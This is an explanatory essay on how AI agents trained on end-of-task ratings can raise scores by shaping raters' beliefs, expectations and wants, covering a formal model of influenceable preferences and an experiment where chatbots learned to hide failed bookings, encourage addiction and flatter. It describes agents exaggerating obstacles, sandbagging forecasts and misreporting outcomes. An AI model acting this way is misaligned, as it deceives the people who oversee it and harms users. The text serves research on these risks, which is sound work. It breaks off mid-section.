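# How AI agents can shape the beliefs and expectations of the people who will grade them

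## How a final rating can rise without better work

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, reports to the person it works for and chooses what to do next. That person often rates the finished work, and developers can use the ratings to compare and train agents. The rater, either that person or a model standing in for them, judges the work after hours or days of reading the agent's messages. An agent can therefore earn a higher rating by doing better work, or by changing what the rater believes, expects or wants before the rating.

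Suppose an agent spends two days moving a company's customer database from an old server to a new system. The job goes reasonably well. Every record arrives, but the website is down for three hours, and the new system has no equivalent of the weekly sales report that the old one emailed to managers. Based on these facts alone, the client would rate the job 7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

The agent could get more than a 7 for exactly this result by changing what the client expects, believes or wants. On the first morning, it could forecast a full day of downtime and some lost records, although its own test runs point to three hours and no losses. It could exaggerate routine obstacles, so that the progress report describes a ten-minute fix to a mismatch in how the two systems store dates as a corruption that threatened the whole move. Or it could remark now and then that emailed reports are outdated,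 until the client no longer minds that the report is gone.

### Ratings as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. No formula captures what makes a chatbot's reply good, so developers ask people. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and the first model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. An end-of-task rating extends this to a whole job, with the rater giving one judgement, at delivery, of everything the agent did.

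If the client's 9 becomes the reward for the database job, training can credit every step before it, including the gloomy message on the first morning. The rating doesn't record why the client was pleased, and the agent doesn't need to understand any of this. If jobs that open with a gloomy forecast end with slightly better ratings, gloomy forecasts become more common over thousands of jobs.

A reward model can score replies by how much they change a person's beliefs as easily as by their quality. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes one built from 56,283 political conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points to an average opinion change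 of 7.3 on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The study rewarded persuasion deliberately, whereas in the database job the rating would reward it unintentionally.

### What goes into the number

One can write the rating as

*R* = *f*(*o*, *b*, *e*, *w*)

where *o* is the outcome, *b* is what the rater believes about the outcome and the work behind it, *e* is what the rater expected before delivery, and *w* is what the rater wants. Better work changes *o*. Over two days the agent can affect the other three as well. It writes the reports from which the client forms *b*, and its forecasts may be the client's main basis for *e*. The client's wants look more fixed, but a discussion of priorities is a normal part of any such job. In practice much of *o* reaches the rating only through *b*, since a client cannot mark the agent down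 for a damaged record that nobody has opened.

A made-up version with numbers shows how the routes work. Let *V* be the value the client places on the result as the client understands it, let *d* be extra credit for a job that looked hard, and let

*R* = *V* + ½(*V* − *e*) + *d*

With *V* = 7, *e* = 7 and *d* = 0, the rating is 7. It rises to 8 if a gloomy forecast lowers *e* to 5, or if a dramatic progress report raises *d* to 1. If the missing sales report had taken a point off *V* and the client stops caring about it, *V* becomes 8 and the rating 8.5. Experiments would have to measure how large these terms are in real people. The ½ could even be negative, if a gloomy forecast makes the client see the result more negatively (psychologists have studied both possibilities). When the client's wants change, it is also no longer obvious whether to judge the result by the old wants or the new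 ones, and that problem needs its own formal model.

### Why length matters

A chatbot that answers one question has one message in which to influence its rater, while the database agent can send messages for two days. Back-and-forth does seem to increase influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with a model, averaging nine minutes, shifted opinions 41 to 52% more than a single 200-word message did. But influence does not simply grow with each message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after each message from a persuasive model. About half barely changed their belief, and the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Both studies used short conversations with a model instructed to persuade, so neither measures how two days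 of progress reports affect a client.

Over a long job the agent also learns about the rater: which summaries the client opens, what the client's boss will ask about, which words calm things down. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of context from 38 users and found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in the model's agreement with the user (+45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a similar pattern for memory systems that carry notes from one session to the next. But in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, information about the person added less than half a point of opinion change on average. A client's habits on a particular job may be more useful to an agent than age or party, but those experiments did not test that.

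The work nobody sees is probably the strongest reason to worry about length. A two-day move can involve thousands of commands, and the client reads a summary. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, most of them at one company, and found that they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which people caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session ran. When the rater checks less, *b* depends more on the agent's own account.

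### What satisfaction ratings measure

A final rating can rise without better work because ratings often don't follow results closely. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested customer-service agents on retail and airline tasks, with language models playing the customers. Mostly automatic checks, such as whether the right booking ended up in the database, decided whether each task had succeeded. Three people then rated 150 of the transcripts without knowing the outcomes. They were satisfied with 40 of the conversations (5 or more out of 7), but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those. That is a failure rate of 57.5%, compared with 57.3% in the whole sample, so a satisfied rating did not help predict success. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness didn't help either. One transcript that broke off in the middle of the task still received 4.6 out of 7.

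What the rater can see makes a large difference to the rating. When Bodhwani and colleagues gave a judge model the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions, and told it to put task resolution and company policy first, only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% overall. The human panel is also easier to satisfy than real customers in one respect, because its members read other people's conversations, whereas a real customer eventually notices when a refund never arrives.

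Real customers appear in a study by Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, who work for a company that sells this kind of analysis. A language model predicted satisfaction from support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, and the researchers read the 83 chats in which its prediction missed the customer's own rating by two points or more out of five. In 29 of them the problem was still unsolved at the end, yet the customer rated the contact more highly than the model had predicted. One customer was missing a large bag from an order, the assistant could only take down the details, and the customer gave it a 5. But in 23 others the assistant was fluent and polite, left the customer's task only partly done, and got a lower rating than the model had predicted. Manner does not always win. (These are the odd cases by selection, so the counts say nothing about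 how common either reaction is.)

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 312 people used a chatbot to find an embassy on a map. The chatbot was either friendly or curt, but gave the same route. Satisfaction with the conversation averaged about 102 with the friendly chatbot and 96 with the curt one, on a scale from 19 to 133. People with the friendly chatbot also found the embassy more often (76% against 62%), which could have raised their satisfaction. But when a statistical model included both tone and success, only tone predicted satisfaction. Tone did not significantly affect ratings of whether the chatbot had helped solve the task, which suggests that ratings of the work are less exposed to tone than ratings of the experience.

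Agreeing with the user can also raise a rating. Sycophantic replies flatter or agree with the user at the expense of good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of such replies about 9% higher than that of other replies. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that a favourable rating may reflect agreement rather than accurate or useful feedback.

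A user of a coding agent is the closest parallel to the database client. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked such users to rate each stretch of work from one to five stars, across 36,000 sessions. Higher ratings had a real but weak correlation with saving the code to the project (0.10) and with uploading it (0.12). Users rated only about 5% of interactions. The ratings still carried some information, since the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions and found concrete problems such as failed tests and missing software. The correlations may also be weak partly because users rightly value things that a count of uploads misses.

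Agents' own reports can also widen the gap between perceived and actual success. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found that some fully successful tasks left users dissatisfied. It also found failed tasks that seemed done, sometimes because the agent had misreported the outcome.

### Incentive, behaviour and intent

A rating that rewards influence does not by itself make an agent influence its raters. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally says that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. Formal work on changing preferences sets a stricter condition, that every best-scoring strategy changes the rater. Whether an incentive exists depends on the training set-up, including the raters. If gloomy forecasts don't change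 the client's rating, there is no incentive to make them. Long tasks can add incentives, because a system whose training counts many later steps can gain from influencing a person gradually.

Even if the reward favours this behaviour, a trained agent may not have learned it, and only tests of the agent can show whether it has. Training may use too little data, stop too early, or settle on a strategy that earns a decent reward and never find one that earns more. If no agent happened to open with a gloomy forecast during training, the reward could not reinforce doing so. An agent may also exaggerate its difficulties without being rewarded for it, because it learned to write from people who exaggerate theirs.

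Intent also requires that the influence be the reason for the action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that researchers can apply to behaviour. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

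The agent's gloomy forecast in the database job might lower the client's expectations and also prompt the client to make an extra backup. Researchers can test which effect the agent wanted by changing the circumstances and watching whether it still sends the forecast. If the agent drops the forecast when the client would expect little anyway, its purpose was to lower expectations. If it still sends the forecast in that case, and drops it only when the client is certain to make the backup anyway, its purpose was to get the backup made. This inference holds strictly only for an agent that adapts optimally to every change.

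### Honest forecasts and influence for the sake of a rating

Much of what changes a rater's expectations is part of good work. An agent should tell the client that a long outage is possible, that a problem is serious, or that the sales report is not worth rebuilding because no manager has opened it in a year. An agent that never changed the client's expectations would have to withhold warnings. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that change alone is a poor measure of harm, because people change without any manipulation and many of the changes are good for them.

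A better test is whether the influence would still be worthwhile if no rating followed. A sound warning lets the client schedule the move for a Sunday, while an exaggerated one makes the client give up a Sunday needlessly, and its only benefit is a better rating. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar line, defining manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. Here, the client knows that the agent makes forecasts but doesn't know that the exaggerated one is meant to improve its rating.

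The wording of a message often doesn't show why an agent wrote it. "The site could be down for up to a day" is true even if the agent puts the chance at one in twenty, and a careful engineer might write it so that the client plans for the bad case. An agent trained towards high ratings might write the same sentence to raise its rating. It could also have both reasons. Ward and colleagues allow for actions with several reasons, none sufficient alone, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save on tax. Comparing forecasts over many jobs can tell these cases apart, though a client who sees only one forecast cannot do this. If an agent's forecasts are gloomier on jobs that end in a rating than on otherwise identical jobs that do not, the rating explains the difference.

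## A formal model of raters whose preferences the agent can change

Once the client stops caring about the weekly sales report, a higher rating for the database job fits what the client wants now but not what the client wanted before. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The model includes every version of the person that the agent's actions could produce. Researchers can use it to work out what the best-scoring agent would do if the score came from the earlier version, the later version or some combination of them.

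### The parts of the model

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over *n* steps, where *n*, the optimisation horizon, is the number of steps whose rewards are used to evaluate an action during training.

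A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a person whose judgement can change. It has five parts:

- *S* is the set of states of the outside world. In the database job, these cover which records have moved and whether the website is up.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person could be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects how the person evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
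- *A* is the set of actions, including messages to the person.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the transition function. It gives the probability that action *a* leads to world state *s*′ and cognitive state θ′, starting from *s* and θ.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′ | θ) is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, each step has one score. Here each step has a score for each cognitive state, including states the person is not in at the time. On the first morning, the client already has a view about what the agent should do on the second afternoon, but that view may change by then. If some policy is best under every reward function, the disagreement does no harm. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to choose which states' scores to add up.

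Treating θ as one more feature of the world, with a single reward function over the enlarged state, doesn't avoid the choice. Someone still has to decide how that function scores a step that the person would judge differently before and after it. The obvious answer is to score each step by the person's state at that moment, but that is one of the objectives that cause trouble.

In practice, the reward function for a given θ is whatever the best available method for learning preferences would return for the person in that state. Such methods also pick up moods, biases and false beliefs. So a gloomy forecast that lowers the client's expectations and a conversation that changes what the client wants both count as changes in θ.

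### What counts as an influence incentive

The model defines influence by comparing each policy with an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. The person's cognitive state may still change under inaction, and the natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the courses those changes could take. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person.

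The word "every" makes this condition strict. If one best-scoring policy leaves the person's natural course alone, there is no influence incentive, even if all the others are manipulative. The condition is also loose, because it ignores purpose. An objective that rewarded an agent only for acting as randomly as possible would still create an influence incentive if random actions happened to change people's preferences.

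The definition doesn't separate good influence from bad either. Truthful reports also change the client's beliefs, so almost any sensible objective for the database job creates an influence incentive. To find out whether the influence is unwelcome, one has to look at what the best policies do.

### Scoring by the current, first or last version of the person

In the paper's main example, a recommender can either show a user conspiracy content or do nothing at each step. Showing the content puts the user in an influenced state, and doing nothing returns them to the natural state. In the natural state, the user rates doing nothing +10 and conspiracy content −100, even for a future in which they believe the theories. In the influenced state, they rate doing nothing −100 and the content +100.

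The three simplest objectives differ only in the cognitive state that supplies the scores:

- Real-time reward: Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θₜ)
- Initial reward: Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θ₀)
- Final reward: Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θₙ)

Each sum runs from *t* = 0 to *n* − 1. For a user who starts in the natural state, five steps give these totals:

| Objective | Always show conspiracy content | Always do nothing |
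|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Initial reward | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Final reward | 5 × 100 = 500 | 5 × 10 = 50 |

Under real-time reward, the first showing gives a reward of −100 because the user still objects to the content, and each later showing gives 100. Doing nothing is better over a horizon of one step (10 against −100) or two (20 against 0), but when the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy always shows the content.

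Final reward removes even the initial penalty for influence. The first showing scores +100 in retrospect, because the person's final preferences determine its score, even though they objected to it at the time. Influence therefore scores higher even with a horizon of a single step, 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence, since it ignores the evaluations of every earlier version of the person.

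Under the initial reward objective, the agent leaves this user alone, which seems right. But if the user already believes the theories when the scoring starts, the agent keeps showing the content. If the user drifts back to the natural state by chance and wants it to stop, the best policy under this objective is to convert them again. This is reward lock-in, in which the objective holds a person to the evaluations they had at the time of measurement. The paper gives the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants while the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Measuring again later may not help, because a locked-in person can sincerely ask for the same content.

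An agent that maximizes initial reward can also change a person's preferences, even though its objective ignores future preferences, if satisfying the initial ones leads to new ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He will pursue it only if his AI assistant encourages him, and if he becomes a poet he will hate it. Under Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the later Derek would score each step at −10.

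### Ratings that arrive at the end

A rating given at the end of a task reflects the rater's preferences at that point, including any changes the agent has caused. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual training from human feedback, because annotators read the replies in full before comparing them. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a step, the annotator judges after the last step, in whatever state of mind the reply has produced. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information can be understood as ways of making that state of mind more favourable. A long task is more like a conversation that the user rates with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, where each of the agent's turns is a step and the user judges all of them at the end.

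The comparison depends on what counts as a step. If a whole reply is a single step, the same training from human feedback optimises only one step ahead, and the paper also classifies it that way. The match with a DR-MDP also needs the idealised assumptions that the agent's observations reveal the rater's cognitive state, that people in the same state react alike, and that training covers enough people and situations. Without these, the learned reward blends the judgements of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect such a blend to create influence incentives too, though ones that are harder to analyse. The rater is also not always the user. An annotator who reads someone else's conversation is the direct target of any influence the training rewards, whereas in the database job the rater and the user are the same person.

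A made-up choice in the database job shows how an end-of-task rating can reward an agent for changing the client's preferences. Plan A rebuilds the emailed sales report, and plan B replaces it with an online dashboard. The client originally values A at 8 and B at 4. If the agent spends part of the first day promoting dashboards, the client comes to value A at 5 and B at 9. The time and patience used up by the persuasion are worth half a point.

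| What the agent does | Value to the original client | Value to the changed client |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, no persuasion | 8 | 5 |
| Plan B, no persuasion | 4 | 9 |
| Persuasion, then plan A | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, then plan B | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Under final reward, the agent gets 8 for delivering plan A without persuading the client, and 8.5 for persuading the client and delivering plan B. It chooses persuasion, and would do so as long as the penalty for persuading was below one point. Under initial reward, it chooses plan A, which earns 8, because persuading the client and delivering plan B earns only 3.5. Real-time reward gives the same result as final reward here, because the client has already changed by the time plan B arrives.

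The changed client's 9 is sincere, so asking whether they are really satisfied would not expose the problem. But comparing 8.5 with 8 assumes that a point from the changed client is worth the same as a point from the original one. Nobody has to defend that assumption when ratings become rewards, because training treats a rating the same way whichever client gave it.

### Why a shorter horizon is not always safer

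Developers could respond by limiting the time horizon over which the agent is trained to maximize reward. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether this would help, and some suggested lengthening the horizon instead. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent cannot learn a strategy that takes ten messages if its training horizon is only five. Shortening the horizon removes only the slow strategies.

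A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to make up for the reward it loses by changing someone. It usually loses some, either directly, like the first −100 in the conspiracy example, or because it could have spent the time on something useful. Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise for real-time reward, in problems with two cognitive states, no randomness, and no way back once the agent has changed the person. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person.

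In the proof, reaching the point of influence takes a fixed number of steps, and the agent can lose only a limited amount of reward in doing so. From then on, the influencing policy earns more reward per step than competing policies, by at least some minimum amount on average, so its total eventually exceeds all of theirs. The theorem does not specify how soon this happens. If the agent loses 100 points making the change and then gains 0.01 per step, it needs 10,000 steps to make up the loss.

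But a longer horizon can also lead an agent to account for rewards it would later lose by influencing users. A recommender that looks one step ahead serves clickbait, because clickbait gets the best immediate response. The user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations, and later rewards fall. A recommender with a longer horizon accounts for that fall and serves news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Even then, if the sequence has a fixed end, the policy that maximises real-time reward serves clickbait at the last step, because there are no later rewards for the disillusionment to reduce. A database agent whose training ends at delivery is in a similar position on its last day, since a damaged record that the client discovers a month later does not lower the rating.

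These effects can combine, so no horizon is safe in general. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not optimal with two to five, optimal with 6 to 15, and not optimal again from 16 on. When several kinds of influence are available, lengthening the horizon to remove the incentive for clickbait might create an incentive to encourage addiction.

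It can also be hard to tell what the horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. The system planned only one step ahead, but its predictions depended on everything that would follow. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeatedly retraining such a system leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. The same reasoning applies to an agent that learns to predict the job's final rating at each message. Its effective horizon is the whole job, even if it never plans beyond the next message.

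### Eight objectives compared

Since no horizon solves the problem, the paper compares eight possible objectives. The table shows the best policy under each objective for the reluctant poet and for the conspiracy example with a user who starts in the natural state and a horizon of at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Conspiracy example | Poet example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
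| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Show the content | Leave alone | Pays for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show the content | Encourage until the last step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage | Reward lock-in; later versions may suffer |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions expected at each step under inaction | Leave alone | Encourage | Gives up on improving the natural course |
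| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with any departure from the natural course forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | May allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leave alone | Encourage | Misses delayed costs; limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone must pick the right version |
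| ParetoUD | Every version, compared with inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both people alone. The constrained objective does so by ruling out influence altogether, which would also rule out a tutor who gets a pupil interested in mathematics. ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, permits influence that nobody objects to. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if every version of the person values it at least as highly as inaction:

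*EU*(π | θ) ≥ *EU*(inaction | θ) for every θ

Here *EU*(π | θ) is the expected total reward of policy π when the version in state θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for some version and at least as good for all the others. The test generalises a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that a person should agree to a nudge both before and after it. Other writers had argued that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges it beneficial afterwards, but Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement.

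The test can allow real help. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so the agent may encourage either one. In the conspiracy example, the natural user loses 110 points every time the agent shows the content instead of doing nothing, so every policy that ever shows it fails and only inaction passes. Inaction always passes because the test compares each policy with inaction.

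ParetoUD would also handle the choice between the sales report and the dashboard well, at least if doing nothing is worth 0 to both versions of the client. Persuasion followed by plan B is worth 3.5 and 8.5, so it passes the first test. But plan B without persuasion is worth 4 and 9, which is better for both, so Pareto efficiency rules out the persuasion. The criterion doesn't determine whether the agent should choose plan A or plan B. But if the client would have carried out plan A without the agent, inaction is worth 8 and 5. Plan B then fails because the original client values it at only 4, and the agent can do no better than inaction.

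### What the model leaves open

So the answer can depend on what would have happened without the agent, which is hard to determine outside toy examples. Social media researchers have compared recommendation systems with a chronological feed, with random recommendations and with no platform at all. In the database job, inaction could mean that the client keeps the old server, hires a contractor, or gets the same work from an agent that sends no messages. The last comparison isolates the effect of the messages, but it also treats the absence of a useful warning as normal.

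Even with a clear baseline, the mathematics does not determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues show this by keeping the numbers of the conspiracy example and changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to a nudge. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave its user alone, but any rule that uses only the states, actions and scores must treat both cases the same way. One could object that the description leaves out something relevant, such as whether the influence relies on false claims. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that designers could specify everything relevant in advance for an agent that meets many kinds of people and tasks.

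The paper describes a person with two cognitive states who wants the agent to do nothing in either state. In one state, the person gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and in the other, 25 and 20. Real-time reward still favours influence at every step except the last, because influence keeps the person in the state with the higher scores. This counters a possible defence of real-time reward, that if the scores in the conspiracy example are right, turning the user into a contented believer really is best. With ratings, the two states could be a strict and a lenient rater, and an agent could gain by making its rater more lenient even though the rater doesn't want this in either state. Under final reward, one push just before the rating is enough to raise the total over ten steps from 50 to 245.

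The original user also cannot protect themselves by scoring conspiracy content far below −100. The influenced user could respond by scoring it far above +100, and neither would have a reason to stop making their scores more extreme.

The model also assumes that the agent can change what people value. *The levers of political persuasion*, discussed earlier, measured political opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports experimental evidence that chatbots can also cause lasting changes in moral values, in a chosen direction and within a particular domain. This supports the premise that θ can change, but it does not show that an agent would change θ to improve its rating. Neither this experiment nor the DR-MDP examples, which use invented numbers, show how large the effect would be in a real job.

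### Later work on limits and legitimacy

Some later work accepts influence and tries to limit it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on DR-MDPs. They criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, and regard influence as natural and unavoidable. Their model separates the person's beliefs about the world from the person's preferences, whereas Carroll and colleagues combine the two in θ. It also separates the agent's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an interface presents the options. The agent maximises an estimate of the person's well-being within several constraints. Three of these can be tried out on the database job.

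Epistemic integrity requires the agent not to increase the expected error in factual beliefs that shape the person's preferences. If the client's beliefs about downtime affect what the client wants from the job, this requirement would forbid the exaggerated forecast. It would not stop the agent from promoting dashboards without making false claims, since liking dashboards isn't a factual error.

Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events. But Kanwal and Tran measure regret by the preferences the person holds at the end, the same preferences that determine final reward, so a client whom the agent has completely won over to dashboards has no regrets.

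That leaves bounded influence. At each step, one measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy and under a baseline policy. The total over all steps must stay within a budget *B*, and no single step may exceed a limit δ. A small enough budget would block the persuasion. It would equally block a good argument that changed the client's mind by the same amount. The baseline remains too, though it need not be inaction, and for an AI tutor it could be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the distance measure and the baseline open. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing course already involves harm, as with addiction. (Training methods that penalise shifts in preferences, or remove the credit for causing them, are a separate line of work.)

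Lock-in has received a model of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, the assistant's picture of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α towards the assistant's picture and a fraction *w* towards what present circumstances call for. Neighbours and chance also have an effect. Without those two, and if circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, the rules leave the user behind by

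(*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the user lags four times as far behind as someone without an assistant. Raising λ to 0.3 cuts this to twice as far. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants which update their picture faster reduce the risk of lock-in. However, the pull towards the assistant's picture is an assumption of the model, and they did not measure it in users. Faster updating also doesn't help with the problem of final reward, because an assistant that has just changed its user's mind would immediately adopt the new preference as its target.

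Other researchers have looked for signs that a change in preferences is legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers have to know why a person's moral preferences changed before deciding which ones an AI system should follow. Later answers deserve more weight if people thought harder the second time, but if the answers merely fluctuate, training should treat the variation as noise.

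*Who's in Charge?* (2026) proposes practical criteria for judging whether an AI system has distorted a user's values in a real conversation or the user has developed them legitimately. Signs of distortion include later feeling "talked into" a moral position, or adopting the system's moral framing wholesale and then rejecting it. Signs of legitimate development include pushing back, reaching a view that fits one's deeper commitments, and owning the result ("I've decided"). These criteria use information about how the change came about, which the scores in a DR-MDP leave out. They work best when the person comes to regret the change. A client who now sincerely prefers the dashboard has nothing to regret and may well say "I've decided", whether the agent gave good advice or acted to raise its rating.

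## Chatbots trained on simulated users' approval

An objective can reward a model for influencing users without training ever producing that behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training does produce it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, which are language models that play the user and often supply the rating as well. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that is weak by the standards of late 2026, and its conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiment can show what this kind of reward can teach a model, but not how often today's agents influence users in this way.

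### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a batch of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations for them, so that the assistant never met the same one twice. The assistant replies, and a rating model with instructions to predict the user's rating scores each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues averaged over the probability *p*(*k*) that the rating model gave to each score *k*:

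*r* = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*), for *k* = 1 to 10

If the rating model assigns 50% probability each to a 6 and an 8, the reply scores 7. A conversation with two replies gets the average of their scores.

Chatbot companies usually receive thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks rather than scores. To imitate this, the researchers labelled the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest. Out of 160 conversations, this gives ten of each. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the replies in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated assistant held the next batch of conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

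Training treats every reply in a thumbs-up conversation as a good example, so an early message can get credit for a later score. But the simulated user scores each message as it arrives and never judges the whole conversation at the end. In DR-MDP terms, this is real-time reward over one or two steps, not final reward.

### Four kinds of conversation

| Setting | Replies per conversation | The simulated user | What the assistant learned |
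|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Struggles with a habit such as gambling or drug use, and wants approval for giving in | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket | To hide a failed booking, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Action advice | 2 | Cannot decide whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
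| Political questions | 1 | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the assistant behaved well apart from some lapses in action advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The researchers were surprised because the training loop finds new behaviour only by random sampling, and the best-rated replies often contradicted the model's earlier safety training. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times the size of Llama-3-8B, developed the same behaviours.

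Action advice is the setting where influencing the user's decision can raise a later rating. After the assistant's first reply, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the action, and the simulation drew the user's decision from that probability. A user who went ahead reported a good experience and was then in a better mood when rating the next reply. So an assistant that left out the dangers of smoking in its first reply could get a better rating for its second.

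### The booking assistant

In a typical booking conversation, a user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary and gives the date and theatre. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns a database error. Everything up to this point is scripted, and the tool fails every time. The assistant then chooses what to tell the user, who can see neither the call nor the error. In the assistant's instructions, Williams and colleagues told it that the user would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The rating model's instructions include the line "The user doesn't like errors."

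No reply can get the user a ticket, so the outcome *o* in *R* = *f*(*o*, *b*, *e*, *w*) is fixed at failure. Almost any increase in the rating therefore has to come from changes in what the user believes, expects or wants, though a clearer apology might count as better work. Telling the truth tends to get a low score, and the assistant learned three ways to avoid one.

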